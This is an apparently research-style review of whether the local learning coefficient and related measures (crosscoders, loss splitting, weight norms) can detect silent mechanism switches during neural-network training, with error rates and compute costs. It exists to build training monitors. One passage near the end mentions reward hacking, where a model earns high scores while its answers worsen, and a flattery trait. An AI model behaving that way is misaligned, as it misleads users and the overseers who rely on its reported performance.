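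Researchers can detect the loss of a method they want to keep without knowing what will replace it. In 2023, Singh and colleagues misidentified the replacement, but the in-context test still showed the loss of copying. They described the replacement as pure storage in the weights, although accuracy on the test for such storage rose only very slowly. Two years later, the hybrid test identified the method the network had actually adopted.

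## When does the learning coefficient miss a switch or signal one that did not happen?

The LLC might detect some switches, as it did in the regression runs, and miss others. The reason is easier to see in a network small enough to analyze exactly. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior of such a network, and the samples changed solution between 600 and 700 examples. They also trained the same kind of network by gradient descent and estimated the LLC during training.

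### Jumps in a toy autoencoder

Their network takes six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, compresses them into two, and is trained to reconstruct the six. Twelve of its 18 weights define one arrow in the plane for each input, and the other six shift the outputs up or down. In good solutions, the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon.

The exact LLC of the solutions below is half the number of independent weight changes that affect the loss. For a hexagon, rotating the whole figure is the only change that doesn't affect the loss, which leaves 17 independent changes and an LLC of 8.5. A pentagon leaves one input out, so that input's three weights (its arrow and offset) can also change without affecting the loss. This leaves 14 independent changes and an LLC of 7. In a third solution, the arrows also form a pentagon, but the network always outputs 1/12 for the missing input,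 which is that input's average value. Changing those three weights now affects the loss, so the LLC is 8.5 again.

| Solution | Exact LLC | Estimated LLC | Standard deviation between sampling chains | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 7.7 | 0.85 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.27 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.59 | 0.0482 |

Chen and colleagues trained from 30 seeds, starting near a square because that made transitions easier to observe. Seven runs moved from one solution to another, and the estimated LLC jumped at each transition. In several of these runs, a type of square became a pentagon, which lowers the loss from 0.104 to 0.069 and raises the estimated LLC from 5.8 to 7.7.

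This is good evidence that the LLC responds to a real change of mechanism, because the solutions before and after can be read directly from the weights. But the loss also dropped at every transition, so none of them was silent. The run-by-run plots cover only runs with a transition, so they don't show how often the estimate jumps without one.

### The same experiment with a control

A 2026 forum post described a tougher test on the same family of models. Only about five of 20 seeds followed the expected course, in which the effective rank of the weights (roughly, how many directions they use) stayed near 1.81 and then jumped to 2.00. With so few runs, the true share could plausibly be between 11% and 47%.

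That figure measures how often the network jumped, not how often the LLC detected a jump. Chen and colleagues' seven in 30 gives nearly the same range, 12% to 41%. When a clean jump occurred, the LLC at the jump was consistently higher than at random points in the same run, which agrees with the earlier result. The low count is a reason not to draw conclusions from one seed, even in an easy setting. This network is a toy model of superposition, and *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, which advocates the LLC, lists such models among the places where predicted transitions are easiest to confirm.

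The control is a more serious problem because its LLC drifted about three times as much at a sparsity of 0.3 as the LLC did at the usual sparsity of 0.7, even though the control network keeps two inputs and makes no jump. Part of that gap may come from the sampler. If sparsity means the chance that an input is zero, as it usually does in these models, each input is active 70% of the time in the control and 30% in the main runs. A direction that matters only when a particular input is active is then 2.3 times as steep in the control, and for shallow directions the estimated LLC is proportional to steepness. The control network also had to learn its two inputs from scratch, which is a real change even without a jump.

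The post also includes a possible miss. The network's features appeared around step 700, but the effect on the LLC came with the much later jump in rank. One unreviewed post about one tiny architecture isn't enough to estimate the LLC's error rate, but it is evidence against the broad claim that a drifting LLC means a circuit is forming. The maze networks provide some independent evidence against that claim, since their LLC also drifted while their policy hardly changed.

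### Switches that leave no mark

Two different mechanisms can have the same loss and the same LLC. In the toy autoencoder, swapping the roles of two inputs changes neither, so a pentagon that leaves out input 6 has exactly the same loss and LLC as one that leaves out input 1. By Chen and colleagues' loss formula, the average squared error is 0.333 when the missing input is active and 0.016 when any other input is. A network that moved from the first pentagon to the second would stop reconstructing input 1 and start reconstructing input 6, but its loss and LLC would return to their old levels. Measuring the loss separately for each input would reveal the change.

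Two attention heads in the same layer can likewise trade all their weights without changing the function the network computes. The LLC stays the same too, because relabelling the weights is a smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Varadarajan and colleagues make a related point about finite symmetries, which create no new flat directions. Two identical copies of a low-loss region have twice the volume of one at every tolerance, which changes the constant in the volume law but not the exponent. After a head swap, the algorithm is unchanged, but a probe on the old head reads the wrong component. Refined LLCs would reveal the swap, because the two heads' values would trade places.

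Unrelated algorithms in large networks probably rarely have exactly equal LLCs, but a noisy estimate can miss a switch even when the LLCs are only close. The exact LLCs of the two pentagons differ by 1.5. With ten sampling chains averaged at each checkpoint, the scatter in the table implies a standard error of about 0.5 for the difference between two estimates. An alarm set at two standard errors would go off about seven times in a run of 150 checkpoints through noise alone. An alarm set at three standard errors would give only 0.4 false alarms per run, but it would miss the real change of 1.5 nearly half the time.

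Gradual switches are even harder to detect. Suppose the LLC falls by 20 as one mechanism fades into another over 200 checkpoints, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 4.2, as they do for Hoogland and colleagues' regression model. The LLC then changes by 0.1 per checkpoint, which is too little to detect by comparing neighbouring checkpoints. Comparing each checkpoint with the first eventually works, but the expected difference reaches three standard errors only after 178 checkpoints, when the switch is 89% complete. A plateau finder would not help, because there is no plateau between the two mechanisms.

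Grokking may be a case where the local learning coefficient (LLC) misses a switch. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained a small network on addition modulo 53 and compared the LLC with a count of the features the network uses. The LLC rose early and then declined smoothly, while the feature count dropped sharply when the network generalised. The two measures still correlated strongly over the run (r = 0.908), so a strong correlation between the LLC and another measure doesn't guarantee that the LLC can date a switch.

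### Alarms without a switch

The estimated LLC can also change when the mechanism stays the same. The two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)² has the same exact LLC and gives the same outputs everywhere on the curve ab = 1. But the loss rises 50 times as steeply around a = 10, b = 0.1 as around a = b = 1. With the sampler settings from Hoogland and colleagues' language model, a perfect sampler would return about 0.49 at the first point and 0.23 at the second. Weight decay pushes the network from the first point towards the second, so the estimate would fall by about half while the network kept computing the same function.

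Attention heads have this freedom on a larger scale. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that a head's attention pattern depends on its query and key weights only through their product, so a change to one set can cancel a change to the other. Suppose each matrix has 64 rows and eight columns. The 1,024 weights can then move in 64 independent directions without changing the product. If every change to the product is detectable from the data and the matrices have full rank, the LLC is (1,024 − 64)/2 = 480. This exact value stays the same as the weights drift along the free directions, but the estimate may change. The layer-normalisation collapse in the regression model is a harder case, because it changed some of the network's answers and nobody has established whether the algorithm changed.

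The weights of real language models keep changing long after behaviour settles. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) tracks the neurons that respond most to each of 169 elements of Python while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trains on two trillion tokens. For the 16 elements whose grammar fixes an upcoming token, the loss on that token reached its floor within the first 4% of training. For all 169, the set of neurons was still changing at the end. Removing the neurons that had mattered at 84 billion tokens did not clearly harm the finished model more than removing a random set.

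In the one layer Wilam measured, the weight norms also grew by more than 80% after the first checkpoint. A detector based on individual neurons or weight norms could therefore raise alarms throughout training. Relabelling neurons does not change the exact LLC, but weight growth that large could change the steepness of the loss landscape and therefore the estimated LLC.

### Detectors with published error rates

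Several 2026 studies report hit rates or false alarms for measures other than the LLC. The most thorough, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), tested a progress measure for induction heads. It tracks how strongly a first-layer head attends to the previous token, which the induction circuit needs before it can work. In 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds, the alarm always came before induction, by a median of 975 steps. The best possible threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice. The measure produced no false alarms in ten networks trained on text without repetition, where induction has no use.

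Howe then invented a language in which attending to the previous token helps with the task itself. The same measure raised a false alarm in all ten networks that could not develop induction. Requiring an early improvement in copying at the same checkpoint removed all ten false alarms, and the median advance notice grew to 1,900 steps.

Howe's grokking experiments give reason for caution about measures that, like the LLC, need no knowledge of the mechanism. One spectral measure appeared to give 34,200 steps of advance warning, but it raised false alarms on new control runs and mostly detected Howe's own interventions. Weight norm gave useful advance warning in ordinary runs, but none when interventions held the norm fixed.

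Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, fitted a linear model to how the probabilities of correct answers changed over short stretches of training, and raised an alarm when the fit broke down. On new seeds, the alarm detected four of the five runs that grokked but also went off in six of the 12 that didn't. If one run in ten grokked, those rates would produce 45 false alarms for every eight correct ones. On an earlier set of seeds, the same rule detected nothing. Weight norm was better at ranking whole runs, placing a grokking run above a non-grokking one 98% of the time, compared with 41% for their measure, but it never went off when used as a timed alarm.

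Another alternative to the learning coefficient takes little compute and uses two batches of data. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, took a step on one batch and then the other, repeated this in the opposite order, and measured the distance between the two resulting sets of weights. A large distance means the loss landscape is strongly curved. On SCAN, a task that turns written commands into sequences of actions, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and the signal appeared before grokking in 11 of those 12. Only one run failed to grok, which is far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

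Held-out loss can detect training damage as early as measures of a model's activations. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, continued training a 0.6-billion-parameter language model from a shared healthy checkpoint. One branch trained normally, and the others used too high a learning rate, repeated the same eight examples, or switched to a new subject. Wang set the alarm thresholds on two seeds and tested them on a third, rotating the seeds. Measures of how many directions the model's activations use detected the damage in all nine tests, within 10 to 60 steps. They detected it before the held-out loss did in only one test, by 10 steps, and they gave a false alarm on healthy training.

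The repeated examples raised those measures, although most people who use them watch for a fall. An LLC detector also has to check for both rises and falls. Chen and colleagues' LLC estimates rose at each transition, but in *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* the LLC fell as attention heads specialised.

### A fair test for the LLC

The test first needs a set of runs in which researchers have confirmed a switch by editing the network. The character-labelling and Markov-chain experiments already come close to providing this. Their switches take many steps, so the test should record both when the new method starts to affect answers and when it takes over. A signal that arrives long after the takeover shouldn't count as a detection.

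The control runs should resemble the switching runs in everything except the switch. Singh and colleagues' two-layer network kept copying when the prompt contained the query image itself, and some of Gibson and colleagues' 64 networks never formed the counting circuit, so they had no counting method to lose. Researchers can also run a control without any training by taking a checkpoint, swapping its heads or rescaling its query and key weights so that every output stays the same, and estimating the LLC again. Any alarm would be false because these changes leave the mechanism intact.

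*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that, in networks of about 12,000 parameters, changing the number of processor threads or moving from a CPU to a GPU flipped the outcome of a sixth of runs with the same seed. A comparison between switching and control runs should therefore pair them by seed and keep the hardware fixed.

*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) notes that effective rank and Fourier measures are still changing when a network generalises. A single reading at that moment can misrepresent the finished mechanism, so the test should also take readings before and after the switch.

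Researchers would have to fix the sampler settings and the alarm threshold on separate seeds before scoring anything. Choosing the settings that give the smoothest estimates is unreliable. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) tried this on deep linear networks, and the chosen settings typically pulled the sampler so strongly towards the checkpoint that the estimates became about 100 times smaller. The relative drift between networks of different widths grew, even though the theoretical global coefficient was constant. The paper partly attributes the drift to a real difference between local and global coefficients, but settings that explore almost none of the landscape would be a poor choice for a detector either way.

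The alarm can use only checkpoints that exist when it goes off. Hoogland and colleagues drew their stage boundaries by smoothing the local learning coefficient (LLC) curve of a completed run, so each boundary depends partly on later estimates. Barez and colleagues say that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

Weight norm, the Hessian trace, Xu's two-batch signal and the held-out loss should be tested on the same checkpoints as the LLC, with thresholds tuned equally carefully. The Hessian trace is an important comparison because it peaked together with the LLC in Cullen and colleagues' grokking runs. The comparison should report each measure's hit rate, false-alarm rate per run and typical lead or delay, since Howe's loss threshold ranked runs perfectly well but gave almost no warning.

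Adding artificial steps and slopes to real LLC curves would show how large or sudden a change must be for the detector to find it. Wilam ran a similar check to find out whether his rule could have detected neurons settling. He inserted artificial settlings into the measured curves, and the rule found about 99% of the abrupt ones but missed every gradual one that began at a trillion tokens or later. It made no false detections in 338 unaltered curves.

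The number of control runs limits how low a false-alarm rate a study can establish. Howe's combined measure made no false alarms in 33 controls, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 controls with no false alarms. This is feasible for very small networks, since Howe did all the training on one graphics card. But Hoogland and colleagues needed roughly 200 GPU hours to estimate the LLC through one run of their 3-million-parameter language model, so 300 such controls would take about 60,000 GPU hours.

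## Could these tools work on large language models?

The largest model with a published LLC curve through training is the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, which is roughly 2,300 times the size of Hoogland and colleagues' language model. Urdshals and colleagues measured the LLC of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters to find out whether it predicts how far a model can be compressed.

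### Compression as a check on the estimate

Their main form of compression was quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a limited set of values. With 16 values, for example, each weight takes four bits of memory. For each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss to 0.5 or less. If coarse rounding raises a model's loss only slightly, its weights can change a lot without much effect on the loss, so it should have a low LLC.

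Over a long stretch of training, this critical number rose in a straight line with the estimated LLC (R² of about 0.98). The fit leaves out some checkpoints that fell outside this stretch, and Urdshals and colleagues did not use any from the last third of training, where the original runs seemed unstable. When they replaced large weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the results were mostly the same, though the curve for the largest model flattened late in training.

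The agreement matters because nobody knows the exact LLC of a large transformer, so researchers can't check the estimates the way they did with deep linear networks. Quantisation involves no sampling, so an error in the sampler would be unlikely to produce a matching curve.

The ordering of the estimates has better support than their size. In the theory, the number of bits needed per weight is roughly the LLC divided by the number of weights, times the base-2 logarithm of 1/tolerance. The estimates were in the hundreds. Taken literally, an LLC of 500 in a model with 6.9 billion weights would mean 0.00000007 bits per weight at a tolerance of 0.5, far fewer than any real rounding scheme uses.

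None of this shows that the LLC detects a switch. The LLC and the critical number both rise during training, and two rising curves can correlate closely even if their local changes don't match. Suppose both climb steadily over 20 checkpoints, the LLC from 100 to 500. If a switch added 60 to the LLC from the eleventh checkpoint onwards and left the critical number unchanged, a straight-line fit between the two would still have an R² of 0.99. Urdshals and colleagues had no independently confirmed switches to look for. In all but the smallest models, the LLC rose smoothly, without the turning points that Hoogland and colleagues used to divide training into stages.

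### What the estimates cost

For models with at least a billion parameters, Urdshals and colleagues ran four chains of 100 steps, with 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. That is 26.2 million tokens per checkpoint, equal to 12.5 steps of Pythia's training. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a single H200, a data-centre graphics card.

Now suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens and saves 1,000 checkpoints. A sampling step takes about as much computation as a training step on the same tokens, so token counts give a fair idea of the extra compute:

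| Measurement | Tokens per checkpoint | Share of the training run, for 1,000 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model, chains of 100 steps | 26 million | 0.17% |
| Each of 144 heads and MLPs separately, chains of 100 steps | 3.8 billion | 25% |
| Whole model, chains of 50,000 steps | 13 billion | 87% |

The first row takes little enough compute for routine use, but chains of 100 steps may end long before the sampler has explored the shallow directions around a checkpoint. Hitchcock and Hoogland used 50,000 steps, the setting in the last row, to test their samplers on networks with known LLCs. A large model might need far fewer, since a detector only has to rank checkpoints correctly, but nobody has worked out how many. The middle row shows the compute needed for refined LLCs, which locate a change in a particular head. A model with more than 144 components would need more.

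Most of the compute for validating a detector would also go to control runs, not to estimating the LLC. Ruling out a false-alarm rate above 1% requires about 300 control runs, and for a large language model each one is a full pretraining run.

### A small circuit in a large total

Even a precise estimate might not show a switch in one skill, because the LLC is diluted just as the loss is. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30 and the pull strength γ to 300. At these settings, a perfect sampler would estimate that a quadratic direction of steepness 1 contributes 0.083, instead of its true 1/2. If the direction matters only for 1% of the text, its steepness on ordinary text is 0.01, and its estimated contribution falls to 0.001. A new mechanism that added 1,000 such directions would have a true LLC 500 higher than the old one, but it would raise the estimate by only about 1, in a total of several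 hundred.

If the estimate were measured only on the relevant 1% of the text, the same change would raise it by about 83, but someone would have to know which text to choose.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared the geometry of single components with a known circuit in a pretrained model. They studied how the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, which has 144 attention heads and MLPs in total, closes nested brackets. Using only edits to the network, they identified 26 components that carry out the task. When they removed the directions in which these components store the currently open brackets, the model's accuracy at picking the right closing bracket fell from 61% to 15%, while removing random directions barely affected it.

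Ji and colleagues then measured the loss landscape around every component at all 154 published checkpoints. The standard sampler was unsuitable because its chains moved weights by several times their typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the estimates described a region where the network no longer did the same thing. When the pull back toward the original weights was strong enough to prevent this, the estimates reflected only the pull. The researchers therefore kept their perturbations small enough to preserve the predictions.

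They also replaced the usual loss with the distance between the perturbed model's predictions and those of the checkpoint itself. Every checkpoint is an exact minimum of that distance, which removes the negative estimates that come from measuring a network that hasn't finished training. However, the result describes how tightly the current predictions constrain the weights, whether or not those predictions are good.

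From one checkpoint to the next, each component's total curvature tended to change together with its causal effect, meaning how much the predictions changed when the component was removed. The median rank correlation was 0.51 after controlling for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. Most of this agreement came from a trend that all the components shared, since the correlation was still 0.50 when each component's curvature was compared with the typical causal effect across the whole model. A monitor based on curvature would therefore detect that the model was changing but give little help in locating the change.

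When nβ is large, the LLC estimate measures the number of directions that the predictions constrain. This number was more specific to each component, but it tracked changes in causal effect well only outside the circuit (0.47 for the other 118 components, 0.09 for the 26 in the circuit). Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component gains influence by using the same directions more strongly. Suppose a weight with the value 1 adds s to an output whose noise has a variance of 1. The LLC is 1/2 for any nonzero s, but removing the weight changes the predictions by s²/2, which is 0.005 when s is 0.1 and 50 when s is 10.

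This is a serious problem for detecting gradual switches. If the new mechanism already exists in a weak form and takes over by growing stronger, the number of constrained directions may hardly change during the takeover. In this model, the count also kept rising as Ji and colleagues raised the resolution, growing about 16-fold over the last hundredfold increase in resolution, so a component's LLC depends on the resolution at which it is measured.

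The standard sampler's estimates followed the model's growing ability to track how far back the last open bracket was (correlation 0.46). None of the more careful measurements detected this change. Estimates from a wide region may therefore still be useful, though it is harder to say what they measure. The link between geometry and causal effect was much weaker on natural text with brackets, where the correlation across components at the final checkpoint was 0.16 instead of 0.64. The model learned brackets gradually and partially, so this experiment had no replacement to detect.

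### The heads change and the algorithm stays

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), gives evidence that Pythia's components swap roles while the algorithm persists. They followed the circuits for four simple tasks in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one task, the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At each checkpoint, they scored every connection between components by how much corrupting it would affect the answer, then searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the performance. This set often contains less than 5% of a model's connections.

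In the 160-million-parameter model, a head in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. A head in layer 5 predicted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", until a head in layer 11 took over towards the end of training. Performance on the tasks stayed stable.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the finished model does the name task. Some heads detect that one name has occurred twice, others pass on which name to avoid, and a last group copies the remaining name or lowers the score of the repeated one. The researchers then measured how much of the effect at each of these three steps ran through the expected heads, at every checkpoint after the circuit had formed (about a third of the checkpoints for larger models). The shares were generally above 50%,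 and above 70% for the last step, and they did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

The LLC could raise the same false alarms as a fixed list of heads. Swapping two heads within a layer leaves the exact LLC unchanged, but here the work moved from layer 5 to layer 11, and no symmetry of the network guarantees that such a move preserves the LLC. The estimated LLC of the 160-million-parameter model rose smoothly while the layer 4 head stopped copying names. That could be the correct result when the parts change but the algorithm does not, or the estimate could have been too coarse to detect a change.

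Backup components cause a different kind of miss. Trott describes the problem in a study of how models learn to tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". *How a model got its weights* reports that disabling a relevant head impaired the skill throughout training, but that larger models had considerable redundancy across heads. If either of two heads can do a job alone, disabling one has no effect, and the loss landscape around that head is flat as long as the other keeps working. Ji and colleagues found something similar in the first layer of their model, where removing eight heads together had a far greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. Changes in the heads' separate curvatures tracked their separate effects but not the joint one.

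The shares that Tigges and colleagues computed would make a better detector than a list of heads, because they refer to roles. But they are a retrospective progress measure, since someone had to reverse-engineer the finished model first. They also test for only one algorithm, so if 60% of an effect runs through the expected heads, a second method could be developing in the other 40%.

Tigges and colleagues caution that their tasks were easy enough for small models, and that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Work cited by Barez and colleagues provides some evidence for this. Induction heads, which copy earlier text, turned into heads that carry a compact representation of the task shown in the prompt, and these came to dominate learning from a few examples. This change in what the heads compute is closer to the kind of switch a detector should catch.

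### Splitting the loss without naming a skill

POLCA, Kangaslahti and colleagues' method for splitting the loss, might find a switch even when the mechanism isn't known. At each checkpoint, it collects the directions in weight space along which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out any it already has. It later discards any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole run, because such directions mostly reflect jitter.

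A direction's share of a token's change in loss is approximately the slope of the token's loss along that direction times the distance the weights moved along it. Suppose the weights move 0.1 along direction A and 0.2 along direction B, and a token's loss has a slope of −3 along A and 1 along B. Movement along A lowers the loss by 0.3 and movement along B raises it by 0.2. The token's loss curve shows only the net drop of 0.1, so the method can reveal two changes that partly cancel. A further term corrects for curvature.

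Adding up a direction's shares over training gives a curve f for each token. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the checkpoint t where f bends most, which is where

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest, for a chosen interval Δ. If the average date for a group falls after the overall loss has flattened, they count the breakthrough as hidden. Every curve has a point of greatest bend, even a gentle slope, so a monitor would also need a threshold for how sharp the bend must be.

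This is difficult on a large model because it takes much storage and computation, and because the saved checkpoints are far apart. Each direction has one number per weight, so a model with 6.9 billion weights needs 27.6 gigabytes per direction at four bytes each. Keeping one direction from each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints would take about 4.3 terabytes, and the method also needs the slope of every token's loss along every direction. The approximation is also accurate only over short distances in weight space. Kangaslahti and colleagues recorded the loss every 20 steps in the arithmetic experiment, whereas Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

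### Tracking features across checkpoints

Crosscoders already run on billion-parameter models. A crosscoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained one on 32 checkpoints of the same model at the same time. For any token, a feature has the same level of activity at every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own direction and strength for that feature. If a feature is not used at some checkpoint, the penalty for using many features pushes its strength there towards zero. Plotting a feature's strength over the 32 checkpoints therefore shows when it formed and when it faded.

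One study applied crosscoders to the middle layers of the Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features existed in the random starting weights and gradually decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. Around step 1,000, most features turned to a nearly perpendicular direction, then rotated only slowly. A crosscoder can follow this rotation, but a probe trained before step 1,000 would fail afterwards even if the information were still there.

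The features also changed roles within a task. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to match the verb to "teachers" despite the phrase in between. Ge and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to getting the verb right at each checkpoint. Three features each contributed the most at different checkpoints. One marks compound subjects and the phrases that follow a noun, and the other two mark where such a phrase ends, one of them more accurately. When Ge and colleagues removed the few dozen features that contributed most, performance broke down at checkpoints across training.

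This record is useful for finding a silent switch because it shows which parts replaced one another. It doesn't show whether the algorithm changed, which takes the same kind of circuit analysis as before to decide. Replacing a rough detector of phrase endings with a better one, for example, looks more like refinement. Because the activity level is shared, the crosscoder would also tend to record a feature that came to respond to different tokens later in training as one feature fading and another appearing, even if the same part of the network did both jobs.

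The dictionary itself can be much larger than the model under study. For the 160-million-parameter model, Ge and colleagues used up to 98,304 features, and each checkpoint needs its own weights for reading and writing them. At that size, the dictionary for a single layer has 4.8 billion weights, about 30 times as many as the whole model. Memory and compute grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Even the smaller dictionary they used for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with 32,768 features, would need about 268 billion weights for 1,000 checkpoints.

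Other researchers reduce the computation by training crosscoders on three checkpoints at a time, chosen where performance and internal representations shift most. They then calculate at which of these checkpoints each feature starts to matter for a task. This works if the relevant part of training is already known, but a detector for silent switches can't rely on a shift in performance to choose the checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies a crosscoder to weights instead of activity. It tracks the output layer's row of weights for each vocabulary item across checkpoints, which shows how the model's way of producing each word develops. The paper notes that the resulting set of features is not unique, so a different set might describe the same history.

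### Phases in the predictions

The simplest methods use only a model's predictions. Researchers examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, covering two training sets and three architectures. Three properties of a word explained up to 98% of the variation in the probability the models gave it: how common it is, how common it is after the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. The models also went through the same phases, in which their predictions followed the frequencies of single words too closely, then those of pairs, and then those of longer and longer sequences.

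Trott describes the same order in an earlier study by Tyler Chang and colleagues, who used models of about 124 million parameters. The match with single-word frequencies peaked around step 1,000, followed in turn by the matches with sequences of two, three, four and five words.

A developer could compute these matches at every checkpoint with very little compute and without examining the model's internals. They would reveal a broad change in how the model predicts text. A switch between two ways of tracking brackets or choosing a verb would be much harder to see, because it affects few tokens and both methods may agree on nearly all of them. Such switches would lie in the remaining few percent of variation.

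Comparing several training runs may be more informative. Trott summarises work on Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order from different random starting weights. Their predictions at first converged sharply, then drifted apart, and later slowly converged again, more so in larger models. These results give a baseline for how much two ordinary runs differ at a given point in training. A run whose predictions suddenly moved away from all the others would deserve a closer look. However, few developers train a large model more than once, so they could rarely make this comparison.

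### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers adjust a model by training it on selected examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). A switch in mechanism at this stage could invalidate a safety test that the model has already passed. These runs are short, so estimating the LLC can use more tokens than the training itself. For example, estimating it at 20 checkpoints with the published settings would use 524 million tokens, about five times as many as a fine-tuning run of 100 million tokens. For a model the size of the largest Pythia, the estimates would still take only about 70 GPU hours.

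The sampler runs on fine-tuned models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses it to estimate susceptibilities in a reward model, a network that scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. The reward model was fine-tuned from Gemma 2, an openly published model with 9 billion parameters, and is larger than the largest Pythia model in the compression study. The paper uses the RMSProp version of the sampler that Hitchcock and Hoogland preferred. The work was meant to remove biases from the reward model, so it gives evidence that the computation is feasible but doesn't test whether the computation detects a switch.

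The theory is less secure for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Urdshals and colleagues say their framework does not yet explain what models gain from either. A fine-tuned checkpoint is also no longer near a minimum of the loss on ordinary text, so an LLC estimate on that text can be negative. Measuring the distance from the checkpoint's own predictions, as Ji and colleagues do, would avoid this, but they have tried it only on a pretrained model. For reinforcement learning, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses a version of the LLC based on regret, but its experiments used only small maze networks.

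Crosscoders need little adaptation, since they can compare a model before and after training as easily as two checkpoints of one run. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trains them on the middle layers of language models to study what reinforcement learning changes. Each crosscoder was trained on 400 million tokens, half of them reasoning about mathematics, science and code and half general text. That is about 15 times as many tokens as one LLC estimate uses, though a crosscoder is trained only once for the set of models it compares.

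Barez and colleagues describe two approaches that target specific failures. One finds a direction in a model's activity that corresponds to a trait, such as flattering the user, and tracks movement along it during fine-tuning. This movement correlates with changes in the model's behaviour. The other tries to predict reward hacking, where a model earns high scores while its answers get worse for people. A predictor that used the reward model's uncertainty, the drift in the model's behaviour and the diversity of its answers would rank a case that led to reward hacking above one that didn't 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both approaches resemble progress measures, because someone has to choose the trait or failure beforehand.

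### Who has the checkpoints

Any method that compares stages of training needs checkpoints saved at those stages. Pythia provides unusually many, but after step 1,000 they are 2.1 billion tokens apart. Tigges and colleagues cite earlier work that placed the emergence of induction heads between about 2 and 5 billion tokens. Only two checkpoints, at steps 1,000 and 2,000, fall in that window. A plateau finder or a loss-splitting method would have almost no data, even for one of the best-known changes in language models.

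Many openly released models come only as a finished version. Outsiders can test such a model's behaviour and examine its internals, but they can't tell which method it used halfway through training. The developers of the most capable models do not publish the weights at all, so outsiders can test only those models' behaviour.

The developers can save as many checkpoints as they like, but they have to decide in advance which ones to keep. A model with a trillion weights takes about 2 terabytes per copy at two bytes per weight, so 1,000 copies would fill 2 petabytes. Developers can estimate the LLC during training without keeping a permanent copy. Splicing, editing and crosscoders do require one, so a developer who kept only the LLC curve could see a warning sign but have no earlier network to examine.
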